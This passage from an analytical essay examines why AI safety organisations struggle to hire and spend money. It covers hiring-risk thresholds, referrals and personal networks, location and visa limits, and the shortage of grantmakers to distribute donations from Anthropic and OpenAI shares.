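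For most jobs, nobody has published even that much. Leaders in the 2017 survey valued three years of a senior hire's work at $1 million, or about $28,000 a month. At that rate, an eight-month vacancy would cost about $220,000. That is almost certainly too high for an average vacancy, because the leaders were valuing people who had already proved themselves.

To add delay to the rule, suppose that an empty post does damage of *c* a month, because colleagues must cover the work and projects that depend on it must wait. If the employer rejects today's candidate, it searches for *m* more months and expects to find someone worth *V* on average, allowing for the risk that this person is also a bad hire. Rejecting today's candidate is now worth *V* − *cm* instead of zero, and the threshold becomes (*L* + *V* − *cm*)/(*G* + *L*). *L* includes any damage that continues because a bad hire leaves the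 work undone.

The table uses a gain of 100 and a loss of 400, for which the original threshold was 80%. In the middle two columns, the search fails and the employer drops the post. In the last two, the employer finds someone who is 98% likely to be good, so *V* is 90.

| Further months of search | Search fails, vacancy costs 5 a month | Search fails, vacancy costs 20 a month | Better candidate found, vacancy costs 5 a month | Better candidate found, vacancy costs 20 a month |
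|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 94% | 82% |
| 8 | 72% | 48% | 90% | 66% |
| 12 | 68% | 32% | 86% | 50% |

If nobody better is coming, the employer should hire the candidate with a 77% chance rather than search for another four months, even at the lower monthly cost. If a nearly certain candidate will turn up in four months, the employer should wait at either monthly cost, but if that candidate is eight months away, it should wait only at the lower cost.

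How long an employer will leave a post empty depends heavily on whether it expects to find someone better. Some employers say that suitable people hardly exist. If they are right, they probably won't find one by searching for another few months, and they should take more risks than an employer with plenty of good candidates. They can justify holding out only if a bad hire would be extremely damaging.

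Waiting to hire is worse if timelines are short. If only the next two years of work matter, someone who arrives after eight months has missed a third of that time. In the example with the lower monthly cost, this lowers the threshold from 90% to 83%.

Employers in some other industries seem to worry more about vacancies. One technology professional in the 2026 interviews said the best hiring processes they had seen were those where the employer immediately made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. A commenter who had worked in regulated financial and professional services said firms there mostly accept bad hires as a normal part of business and see an unfilled post as the bigger risk. Those firms are often large, though, and can recover from a bad hire more easily than a charity with nine staff.

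### Does the comparison with grants hold?

Several people in the 2026 interviews found it odd that a field so careful about hiring takes big risks with grants. The rule can explain part of the difference. If a successful grant gains ten times what a failed one loses, a funder needs only a 9% chance of success to break even. A failed grant mostly costs money and ends on an agreed date, whereas a bad employee works alongside other people every day and stays until somebody removes them.

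But the simple rule for hiring treats all good hires as equal, so it ignores the rare large successes that grantmakers are right to pay attention to. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being outstanding (a value of 1,500), a 60% chance of being good (100), and a 30% chance of being bad (-400). The chance of success is 70%, below the 80% threshold, but the average result is a gain of 90, so the employer should hire this person rather than leave the post empty.

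This matters in AI safety because many employers believe that the best people achieve far more than typical ones. *Hiring a couple of lessons* argues that employers who believe this and hire only from a small pool of people with the right commitment or context should worry more about rejecting suitable candidates. It suggests that many effective altruist organisations use their tests in a way that rejects too many of them, though this is only an impression.

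The argument applies to some jobs better than others. In payroll, a brilliant employee adds little more value than a competent one, so an employer loses little by rejecting risky candidates. In a job such as choosing research directions, value keeps rising with ability, so it makes more sense to try a candidate with obvious weaknesses and unusual strengths. A cautious employer that uses the same threshold for both jobs will probably be too strict with researchers.

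### How far can an employer limit the loss?

poppinfresh wondered whether employers were too cautious partly because the loss from a bad hire has a limit. The employer can eventually let the person go, while the gains from a great hire may keep growing. One commenter replied that everything depends on what "eventually" means. In a relative's organisation, bad hires had stayed for years or even decades. The commenter's own employer could dismiss people after two or three months, and so took chances on candidates about whom it had some doubts. One of its best people had a history of getting into disruptive arguments outside work.

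Suppose a good hire gains the employer 100, while a bad hire does damage of 50 a month until they leave and costs 100 to replace. If the employer dismisses a bad hire after six months, it loses 400, so hiring beats leaving the post empty only when the chance of a good hire is above 80%. Dismissal after two months lowers the loss to 200 and the threshold to 67%, while dismissal after two years raises them to 1,300 and 93%. An employer that is unwilling to dismiss anyone therefore has good reason to hire very cautiously, though it could also learn to act sooner.

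The law affects how easily employers can dismiss a bad hire. From 1 January 2027, employees in Britain, where several AI safety organisations are based, will gain protection against ordinary unfair dismissal after six months instead of two years, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. The cap on compensation will also end. British employers will then have more reason to decide quickly whether to keep a new hire, but six months should often be enough. Open Philanthropy, for example, could usually judge its trial research analysts after about two months.

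The legal cost of dismissing someone has so far been modest in most cases. The median award for unfair dismissal was £6,746 in 2023/24, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal factsheet*. That covers only employees who won compensation at a tribunal and excludes lawyers' fees and the time managers spent on the case. About 40% of businesses already use a probation period, which nearly always lasts six months or less.

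Employers can reasonably argue that research takes longer to judge than most work. Some of the people Teichman interviewed for MATS found that three-month projects were often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. A short contract also shifts part of the risk to the new employee. Someone with a secure job and a family may turn down a six-month contract, so the employer could lose some of the experienced candidates it most wants.

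Zabel regrets her own caution but still advises many founders to be careful. She says inexperienced leaders often hand a hard question to a new hire and assume it will be answered well because it is now somebody's job, a mistake she thinks lies behind many failed projects. She thinks bold hiring makes more sense when the work is clearly defined, easy to check and quick to show results, and when the manager is experienced and emotionally ready to dismiss someone. A large programme hiring an events coordinator may meet nearly all of these conditions, while a founder hiring a first researcher to explore an open question meets few.

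### Who is the manager protecting?

A manager may also be cautious for fear of blame. Everyone in a small organisation can see a bad hire and knows who made the offer. Hardly anybody finds out when the manager rejects a good applicant, so people rarely complain about it.

Suppose the organisation would lose 300 from a bad hire and gain 100 from a good one. It should then hire anyone with more than a 75% chance of being good, including a candidate with a 77% chance. But if the manager feels all of the loss and only half of the gain, the manager's threshold is 300/350, or about 86%. The manager will then reject the 77% candidate, perhaps believing that this protects the organisation, even though it would be better off hiring them.

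Zabel writes that her limited tolerance for emotional pain and her concern about her reputation sometimes held her back, including from riskier hires that might have ended unhappily for both sides. This is one person's account of one team. But most managers would be embarrassed to admit such a motive, so the lack of similar statements from others is only weak evidence that they don't share it.

Managers also get little chance to correct the error. In the comments on *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, one person who hires said that they never find out how good the people they rejected were. The post's author replied that employers can learn something, because people in this small community often apply to several similar organisations and some go on to do excellent work at one of them. An employer could review those cases to see what its own process had missed, but this would leave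 out anyone who gave up without getting a job in the field.

Inexperience can produce the same behaviour without any self-interest. One commenter on the 2026 interviews argued that staff in AI safety often take on hiring because nobody else is available, have no clear idea of what a good candidate looks like, and so put off decisions or favour people they already know. Such a manager may apply the rule with a sensible threshold but never feel sure enough about a stranger to reach it.

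It might be possible to tell these motives apart by how managers hire. Managers protecting the organisation should accept more doubt about a candidate when a mistake would do little harm, as with a short contract or work that others will check, and when a post has been empty for a long time with no better candidate in sight. Managers protecting themselves should care more about being able to defend the decision afterwards, so they would favour candidates recommended by a respected colleague and long processes with many interviewers to share the blame. But recommendations and extra interviews can also provide real information, so a careful employer who wasn't worried about blame might use them just as much.

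## How do personal networks, location and visas narrow the pool?

An employer that can't judge strangers well and fears choosing badly has good reason to ask people it trusts to recommend candidates. In the earlier example, five of 500 applicants would do the job well, and only about 15% of those who passed the first screen were suitable. A second independent test of the original 500 raised that figure only to 77%. If a trusted colleague instead recommends four people, two of whom would do the job well, about 95% of those who pass the first screen will be suitable, and phoning the colleague takes far less time than a second test.

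A colleague can recommend only people they already know. If other suitable people have never met anyone the employer trusts, the employer will see them only as names among 500 applicants, or not at all.

### How much a recommendation counts

The people John Teichman interviewed for MATS gave far more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to strong praise from a respected colleague, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. The praise had to come from someone whose standards they knew. Professors' letters counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

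The 2026 interviews about generalist jobs also suggest that employers hire through personal connections. In the first round, four people on the employers' side said they usually did, and all but one of the others implied it. Most worked in governance or in recruiting and training people for the field, so the two sets of interviews cover different kinds of work. Both sets are small, and neither includes a count of actual hires.

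MATS's selection data provide a partial check. Applicants for summer 2026 could name up to two referees, and a language model sorted the referees by type. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often research streams ranked applicants with and without each type of referee. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* makes the same comparison for mentors' ratings of 86 fellows in the previous cohort.

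| Referee's background | Ranked, with and without such a referee | Mentors' average rating out of 10, with and without | Fellows with such a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% and 7.2% | 7.65 and 7.31 | 32 |
| University, AI | 11.3% and 7.1% | 7.18 and 7.67 | 40 |
| Government or policy | 12.2% and 8.3% | 7.30 and 7.45 | 5 |
| AI industry | 10.2% and 8.3% | 7.19 and 7.52 | 21 |
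| University, other science | 9.7% and 8.3% | 7.90 and 7.38 | 9 |
| Other industry | 4.4% and 9.2% | 7.15 and 7.46 | 5 |

Having an AI safety referee was associated with by far the largest advantage in selection. The first row exaggerates this advantage, because those without one include 412 applicants with no recorded referee, most of whom had probably dropped out early. Among applicants who named at least one referee, streams ranked 19.6% of those with an AI safety referee, still more than double the 8.9% for the rest. MATS claims in its summary that government and policy referees counted against applicants, but its table shows the opposite.

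This doesn't prove that having a referee helped anyone get accepted. People with a referee in AI safety have usually done some AI safety work, and mentors may have preferred them for that experience.

The fellows with such a referee later received slightly higher ratings. However, among 59 fellows for whom MATS also had reviewers' scores, those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding the referee's type explained no more. The reviewers had apparently already learned from the application whatever the referee's background could reveal. MATS warns against reading much into this comparison, which covers one small cohort of people who had all been admitted. It also covers only where the referee worked. A detailed account from someone who had supervised the applicant might be much more useful, and Teichman's interviewees said they wanted one.

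### Do referred workers perform better?

Labour economists have studied referrals in much larger samples. In *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (2015), Burks, Cowgill and colleagues examined nine large firms that ran call centres, lorry fleets and technology businesses. Referred workers were about as productive as others on most measures, but they quit less often. Referred drivers also had fewer accidents, and referred technology staff produced more patents. Where the economists could calculate profit per worker, referred workers earned the firm more, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

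In *Why the Referential Treatment?* (2016), Pallais and Sands hired both referred and other workers on an online marketplace to find out why employers prefer referred workers. The referred workers did better than expected from their CVs, so the recommendations contained information that the CVs did not. They did especially well when they worked alongside the person who had recommended them.

An AI safety employer can reasonably prefer referrals for the lower turnover, which would matter as much to a charity with nine staff as to any call centre. But a stranger who comes with a referral isn't necessarily much more able than the best applicant from an open round, and AI safety employers often talk as if the shortage were one of ability.

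Referrals also reach only the people whom referrers know. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018) asked men and women who had applied for work with a firm in Malawi to recommend others. Men recommended few women, although they could name qualified women when the firm specifically asked for them. Nobody appears to have run a similar test in AI safety. Referrals there are most likely to disadvantage people who live far from the main cities, come from another profession, or can't afford months of conferences and unpaid work to meet people who could refer them.

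Ben West, who hires generalists, wrote in a forum discussion in June 2026 that advertising for "highly skilled generalists" mostly tests applicants' self-confidence, while asking for a particular past achievement excludes anyone who has done something slightly different. Asking people he knows well solves the problem, because they will apply the standard roughly as he would, but he added that it also means he doesn't hire from outside his circle. Another commenter called the result musical chairs. If every employer fills its post with someone from a similar organisation, each hire opens another vacancy and the field doesn't grow.

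### Jobs that outsiders never see

Some jobs never appear on a public job board. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that most of the jobs on its board were for people with one to nine years' experience. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but the charity thought they might not advertise many of those jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot also says that much hiring for senior roles and through networks is never posted. Neither source estimates how many jobs go unadvertised, which would be hard to measure because outsiders usually learn of such a job only when somebody announces a new colleague.

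The lifespan of job advertisements is weak evidence of how much employers rely on personal networks. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for technical work such as testing and training AI models, measured how long 500 advertisements stayed up. Half closed within 46 days and a quarter within 19. For jobs in post-training, the stage at which a company shapes a model's behaviour, the median was 19 days. Hannay infers that employers fill most of these jobs with people they already had in mind, so the advertisement is close to a formality.

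That may be true of some posts, but a company that receives 300 applications in two weeks might also close the advertisement quickly. Employers also withdraw some posts without hiring anyone. The median alignment research advertisement stayed open for 41 days, long enough for a genuine open competition. The board covers 94 companies, and many of their jobs have little to do with safety.

Employers may also not know where to look. Żurek wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that there are close to no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, apart from people who organise effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, Żurek explained that such people exist but are very hard to find. They don't share a professional community, and their job titles probably don't include "fieldbuilding", so an employer can't easily search for them on LinkedIn. Another commenter still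 found the claim astounding, because the environmental movement, trade unions and voter registration campaigns have decades of experience at this, and the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, has chapters in every state. Many of these networks are on LinkedIn, the commenter said, and people in AI safety might not be looking in the right places. If so, employers who say nobody suitable exists may only mean that they can't find anyone through their own networks.

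### Signals that insiders know how to send

Outsiders who do find an advertisement may not know how to show they are suitable. In the second round of the 2026 interviews, five people on the hiring side described questions about an applicant's values that really measured familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes the applicant had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Three organisations said they had trouble interpreting experience from elsewhere. Nine applicants said they didn't know what employers were looking for. One had described the same career differently depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about commitment or competence.

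Employers sometimes don't know what they are looking for. Someone who matches candidates with jobs was asked to screen for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", with no agreed definition of any of them. An applicant with about 15 years in senior digital product jobs met organisations that couldn't think of a use for that experience. Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. Yet public health staff often have to make decisions with little information and no established procedure.

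Applicants coming from another country's job market as well as another profession can have backgrounds that employers don't recognize. One of the two interviewers had run operations for small firms in former Soviet countries, and hardly anybody in the field had heard of the university or the companies on their CV.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes what it took for a freelance web designer to become a plausible candidate. She took an introductory course in effective altruism, had two careers advice calls, and volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and a website for the other. She went to a conference in London, where people told her that her skills were needed and that she should become more visible and signal her commitment. After six months of treating her paid work like a side project, she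 had promising leads but no contract.

Six months is a short time for a change of career, and one person's story isn't evidence of how often this happens. But employers could already see Marais's skill at web design in her portfolio, and she was being asked to prove something else. Several people also advised her to write in public, which she doubted was a good use of an operations specialist's time. West shared her doubt and thought applicants should instead demonstrate success at the work they want to be hired for. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed strongly recommended publishing work and attending events, particularly for jobs in Washington. They counted videos and working tools as publishing, as well as essays, which brings their advice closer to West's.

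MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, predicted mentors' choices barely better than chance (AUC 0.53). The number of years an applicant had been involved was a somewhat better predictor (AUC 0.60).

Applicants' views on AI risk mattered more. MATS asked them to put risks from AI in order and scored their answers against a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose answers were closest to it and 3.8% of the fifth whose answers were furthest from it. MATS suggests that this mostly reflects who got through the earlier stages, but the score's AUC fell only from 0.65 among all applicants to 0.61 among those who reached mentors in the empirical track.

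People who have thought hard about AI risk may tend to reach similar conclusions. But people who have spent time with others in the field will also know roughly what ranking to give, while a thoughtful outsider who disagrees will score badly. The question therefore can't separate mission alignment from community knowledge, and employers who ask about values in interviews have the same difficulty.

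Relying on a small network can also hide problems. One interviewee avoided criticising an organisation's hiring process because that organisation was also their reference and was close to other possible employers. Another described researchers who ran operations with no background in it and made decisions that somebody later had to correct. Insiders mostly meet people who did get hired, so they may believe that getting in is easier than it is.

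### Where the jobs are

The 80,000 Hours job board labels its recommended employers by location. The table covers the 45 that work on AI safety or policy, and an employer can appear in several rows. The board lists ERA under the rest of Europe, but the table puts it under Britain because its fellowship is in Cambridge.

| Label | Employers, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| US West Coast (mainly the San Francisco Bay Area) | 22 |
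| US East Coast (many in Washington) | 15 |
| United Kingdom (mainly London) | 12 |
| Rest of Europe | 5 |
| Remote work from anywhere | 16 |
| Visa sponsorship | 12 |

About a third of the employers are open to remote workers, but the share of jobs open to them is probably much lower. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had 95 relevant openings on the board, and none of the three has the remote label. An older count of 112 openings on the same board put 61 in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 everywhere else, including remote ones.

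Twenty-one of the 45 employers have neither the remote label nor the visa label. Some may still sponsor visas, since a missing label doesn't mean they refuse to. But a candidate in Nairobi or São Paulo who relies on the list would reasonably conclude that almost half of these employers are out of reach.

Employers may also limit remote work to exceptional candidates. OpenAI advertised an alignment research job in San Francisco with three days a week in the office and help with moving. It said it would consider exceptional remote candidates who could work independently. A beginner who needs close supervision is unlikely to qualify. Policy work offers even less choice of location, because people who want to influence the US government or the EU usually have to spend much of their time in Washington or Brussels.

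Location also affects selection. One applicant in the 2026 interviews pointed out that a multi-day, in-person work test is impractical for anyone who needs a visa or can't take time off. Fellowships often require a move of several months, which is easier for a recent graduate than for a parent with a mortgage. Żurek, who got her start through Astra in the Bay Area, couldn't imagine becoming a fieldbuilder from outside the community without a similar opportunity.

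### What visas allow

A foreign candidate needs permission to work as well as an offer. The main routes suit some kinds of applicant much better than others.

| Visa | Who it suits | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B (US) | Graduates in specialist jobs | An annual limit for most employers, and a large payment for some hires from abroad |
| O-1 (US) | People with a record of extraordinary ability | Needs evidence such as awards, influential publications or a leading role |
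| J-1 (US) | Interns, trainees and visiting researchers | Temporary, needs an approved exchange sponsor, and requires some holders to go home for two years |
| Skilled Worker (UK) | People with an offer from a licensed employer | The employer needs a licence and must pay at least a set salary |
| Global Talent (UK) | Leaders and potential leaders in research or technology | Usually needs an endorsement from an approved body, but no job offer |

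The US issues about 85,000 new ordinary H-1B visas a year under its limit, and employers enter a draw each March for jobs that can start in October. A company that finds the right person in April will therefore wait about 18 months, if it wins a place. Since February 2026 the draw has favoured better-paid jobs, which hurts junior applicants.

Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit on H-1B visas and can apply at any time. One employer in the field tells applicants that it can probably sponsor an exempt H-1B. The exemption gives a small research charity an advantage over a frontier company. A charity that does advocacy or training may not qualify, because research must be a fundamental part of its work.

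A presidential proclamation in September 2025 weakened that advantage by requiring a $100,000 payment with new H-1B petitions for people outside the US. Cap-exempt non-profits had to pay it too. Official guidance the following month excused people already in the country who were changing from another status, such as a student visa. The proclamation was due to expire after twelve months unless extended, so an employer planning to hire from abroad would need to check whether the payment still applies.

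The payment would affect small employers most. The median advertised salary range on Hannay's board is $210,000 to $325,000, so at a company offering such salaries, the payment would be less than half of a new hire's first-year pay. At a charity, $100,000 might be a junior researcher's entire salary. The rule also gives employers a reason to prefer foreigners who have already studied in America, which gives an advantage to people who could afford to study there or won a funded place.

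The O-1 visa has no annual limit, but it requires a record of achievement that newcomers lack. An established researcher may get one, but a recent graduate or a capable operations manager rarely will. Like employers, the visa system therefore favors people who have already proved themselves.

Britain's Skilled Worker visa has no lottery, but since July 2025 the standard minimum salary has been £41,700, or the usual rate for the occupation if that is higher. Some people early in their careers have lower minimums. A non-profit that has never sponsored anyone must first get a licence and learn the reporting rules, which is a nuisance for an organisation with one operations person. The Global Talent visa doesn't require a sponsor and lets the holder work for any employer, but it is mainly for researchers and technologists.

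No AI safety employer appears to have published how many candidates it lost to visa problems or rejected without consideration because they would have needed a visa. Others who need visas may never apply, so even the employer wouldn't know how many there are.

### Citizenship and security clearance

Citizenship and residence rules give government employers less freedom to choose whom they hire. US federal civil service jobs are generally open only to American citizens and nationals, and a security clearance normally requires citizenship. In Britain, most civil service posts are open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work there, and to some others. But the common level of security clearance normally requires about five years' UK residence, so a strong researcher who arrived last year may have to wait. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, generally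 hires only EU citizens.

The last rule helps explain why the 80,000 Hours survey listed European citizens who know AI safety among the hardest people to find. Most of the field's employers and training programmes are in America and Britain, but American citizens and, since Brexit, British ones usually can't take jobs at the AI Office. The office therefore needs EU citizens who have learned about the field, often abroad, and want to work in government.

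These limits combine with the informal ones. If each of the five suitable people among the 500 applicants has a 40% chance of being willing and legally able to work where the job is, two remain on average, and about 8% of hiring rounds have none. If the employer also insists on someone a trusted colleague can vouch for, and half of the suitable people have such a contact, one remains on average, and about a third of rounds have none. In those rounds, the employer can correctly say that it received 500 applications and found nobody who met all its requirements, although five applicants could have done the work.

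### Is it worth being in the same room?

Employers can reply that nearness and trust improve research enough to justify a smaller pool. There is some evidence for this. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compared on-site and remote teams across 20 million research articles and four million patent applications. The remote teams were consistently less likely to produce breakthroughs, and their members tended to share technical tasks more than the early work of forming ideas. Teams that choose to work remotely may differ in other ways, so distance may not be the whole cause. Pallais and Sands's finding that referred workers did best beside the person who had recommended them also supports seeking both trust and a shared workplace.

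The argument is strongest for a small team working out a new research direction, or a junior employee who needs help several times a day. A researcher who can ask a question across the table may avoid a week of useless experiments. Trust also lets people share half-formed ideas and act on each other's judgement without checking everything.

The case against remote hiring is weaker for work that someone can specify and check, such as payroll, web design or running a standard set of tests. METR, Epoch AI and the Institute for Law & AI are all labelled remote on the 80,000 Hours list, so at least some respected research groups think remote work can succeed. Employers are also often choosing between hiring a remote researcher and leaving the job unfilled. If finding the best local candidate would take another eight months, a remote one has to be only somewhat useful to be the better choice.

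Trust can also form after someone is hired. Teichman's interviewees valued having worked with a person above any other evidence, but an employer can get that evidence about a stranger only by working with them. If every employer waits for others to hire unfamiliar people first, the number of trusted candidates will grow mainly through fellowships, which are also mostly in the Bay Area and London.

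## Is there more money than there are positions that can be filled?

According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, IAPS had considered starting a fellowship but went ahead only after a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving suggested it and provided a grant. The grant created a job helping to run the fellowship, but few qualified people came forward to fill it.

Before donated money can pay a salary, a donor has to commit it and a grantmaker has to approve a proposal. An organisation then has to plan a role, find someone with time to manage the new hire and choose a candidate. A delay at any of these steps leaves money unspent and applicants without work.

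### What donors have promised and what they have paid

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours guesses that the field had received less than $5 billion in total philanthropic funding by mid-2026, so Coefficient's plan for that year equals at least a fifth of the total. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, and the article's author used to work there. But in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, also put its AI grants for 2026 at around $1 billion. That money comes from Good Ventures, Coefficient's main backer, and Coefficient also advises dozens of other donors.

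A billion dollars is a lot for such a small field. If a job costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that money would pay 4,000 people for a year. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025, many of them at companies and government institutes that don't need grants. Some of the money will go on computing, courses and events, or will cover several years. But even if only a quarter of it pays for staff in the first year, it would fund 1,000 jobs.

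Far larger sums may follow, because Anthropic, its staff and its founders have all promised to give away shares in the company, which began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what each promise amounts to. The table values the promised shares at the closing price on 23 November, $87.64, and also includes the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

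| Source | Promised or set aside | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion in shares | No timetable for giving it away |
| Anthropic's staff | About $21 billion in shares | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for staff gifts | About $49 billion in shares | Depends on what staff give |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About $118 billion in shares | Not legally binding; they may have to hold their shares for up to a year |
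| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 | $41 million paid in 2025; $1 billion approved since, with several hundred million paid |

The first three rows total about $144 billion, and each $10 change in Anthropic's share price changes that total by about $16 billion. The price moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

Very little of this money has reached AI safety so far. According to Canelakes, Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $150 million for a programme that places young workers in non-profits, and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. The funding closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI.

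The OpenAI Foundation's recent figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which doesn't give a share for AI safety. One of the foundation's three priorities is "AI Resilience", which includes technical work on reducing AI's risks. But the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American non-profits that provide local services, arts and journalism, and hardly any of that money will create AI safety jobs.

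Nobody knows how much of the new wealth will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff. If 5% of the staff's gifts and the company's match went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get about $350 million a year, roughly a third of what Coefficient planned to spend in 2026. At 20%, it would get $1.4 billion a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives an older forecast of $40 billion a year, but that figure dates from September, before the IPO, and covers all causes.

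### Who has time to give it away?

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, deciding which proposals to fund. Hazell made the estimate in 20 minutes and has little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs brings the total to between 70 and 90. If 30 to 60 grantmakers handle $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

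Hazell, the grantmaker behind the IAPS fellowship, regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough for Coefficient to fund. Coefficient rejected some and left others waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to examine them properly. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel writes that when Coefficient isn't doing something people wish it would, it's often because nobody there has had time to think about it or because it lacks the expertise to judge proposals.

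Mendel's team also provides the best evidence that more grantmakers lead to more grants. The team roughly tripled in size in a year, to three grant investigators, and its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. The team thought the new grants were about as good as the old ones, but nobody outside it has checked. Coefficient may also have been willing to spend more on AI that year even if the team hadn't grown. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, as Żurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

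Funders say they would grow faster if they could find the people. When Coefficient made Mendel an offer, it had no other candidate left for the post. Mendel attributes this to the team wanting people who could succeed as researchers, most of whom would rather do research. In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire, the money usually sat in an account for another year. Coefficient extended the application deadline for that hiring round because too few people had applied. A commenter later posted what they said was the rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications.

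All three posts encourage readers to become grantmakers, and two advertise jobs at Coefficient, so it isn't surprising that they stress the shortage. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage existed. The commenter estimated that the field had about 1,400 people and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. That is about three small organisations per grantmaker, and many of the 28 people work for companies or governments that don't need grants.

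A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the right comparison is with the people who *could* work in the field if somebody paid them. Coefficient's staff also spend much of their time on what they call active grantmaking, which means deciding what the field lacks and then finding a founder to build it. Coefficient closed an open call for proposals so that staff would have more time for this.

Whether the field needs many more grantmakers therefore depends on whether active grantmaking works. The evidence is mostly success stories. For example, a researcher asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and a software company called Theorem. Funders remember such cases, and none of the three posts reports how many similar attempts failed. Another commenter argued that a field with plenty of money and few strong proposals might do better if its grantmakers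 ran projects instead.

### The case that too few new organisations get funded

The wiki entry *Constraints on effective altruism* lists vetting among the movement's scarce resources, alongside talent and money. The idea comes largely from a March 2019 forum post. Effective altruism had billions of dollars and many able people looking for work, and the post included a guess that at least 10 to 20 young organisations wanted to use the money to hire those people. At nine staff each, the average for technical groups in McAleese's data, they would have created 90 to 180 jobs.

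These organisations may not have been good enough, or funders may not have had time to find out. According to the 2019 argument, both were probably true, but the second mattered more. One funder rejected a new group at the interview stage, saying that it lacked the expertise to judge the group's work and relied on references instead. Another group approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and said that it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly. If funders can't judge groups they don't know, they will mostly support established organisations, and the jobs that new ones would have created won't exist.

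The manager of a fund for projects that support effective altruism replied that vetting hadn't been a problem there. The fund had received fewer applications than expected, paid for about a quarter of them and considered about half clearly not good enough. A year later, it still received only about 12 applications per round.

In 2026, AI safety seems to have both slow vetting and too few good applications. Hazell's account of good proposals left in a queue supports the 2019 argument. But Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient hasn't received good applications for many of the gaps it most wants to fill, and faster vetting can't fix that. Funders could also check proposals less carefully. Hazell said in June 2026 that they already check less than they did a year earlier.

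Funding an unknown group can create many places. Coefficient first funded what became MATS in 2019, giving $250,000 to a side project run by students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes about 120 at a time, although that growth took several years and much more money.

### Why money doesn't turn straight into staff

People used to ask the charity evaluator GiveWell why it didn't spend its spare money on more staff. GiveWell's *We can’t (simply) buy capacity*, from 2013, explains that hiring takes up senior staff time now and may add capacity later. GiveWell's leaders usually did a kind of work themselves first, until they understood it well enough to teach it and judge the results. They then gave a promising candidate tasks that were fairly easy to assess, and added harder ones if those went well. Sometimes they couldn't hire because they had no suitable work to hand over.

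GiveWell found it much easier to buy bookkeeping and simple web development, where it could say exactly what it wanted and judge people by their past work. It considered paying outsiders to recruit and manage its staff, but decided this probably wouldn't work because the outsiders would need to understand GiveWell's research to tell whether someone was doing it well.

The essay contains almost no data, but its argument closely fits Coefficient in 2026, which has the money to pay more grantmakers but too few managers to train them. But Mendel's team tripled in a year, and Longview more than doubled. GiveWell claimed that growth was slow and risky, not impossible, so these cases mostly suggest that a determined organisation can sometimes grow faster.

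On the 2019 view, funders should back many more new organisations, which will then hire the people now looking for work. But if GiveWell is right, each new organisation needs experienced people to plan the work and train recruits. Most of them already work at existing organisations, so funding 20 new groups at once could create 20 more employers looking for the same few managers. New groups would help most where a founder brings experience from outside the field. Muehlhauser writes that much of Coefficient's success with active grantmaking has come from finding such people outside its own network.

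Recruiting also takes a long time. GiveWell estimated that 6 to 12 months or more could pass between starting a search and the new hire starting work. If an Anthropic employee gives shares to a charity in mid-May 2027, when the longest lock-up for most staff ends, and a grantmaker approves a proposal three months later, the new hire might start between February and August 2028, up to 21 months after the flotation. An organisation could save some of that time by recruiting earlier, if it were confident the money would arrive.

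### Why good groups can still be short of money

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes helped another funder choose grants, objected that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each make good use of an extra $10 million. He couldn't see why Coefficient needed more grantmakers before it could fund them.

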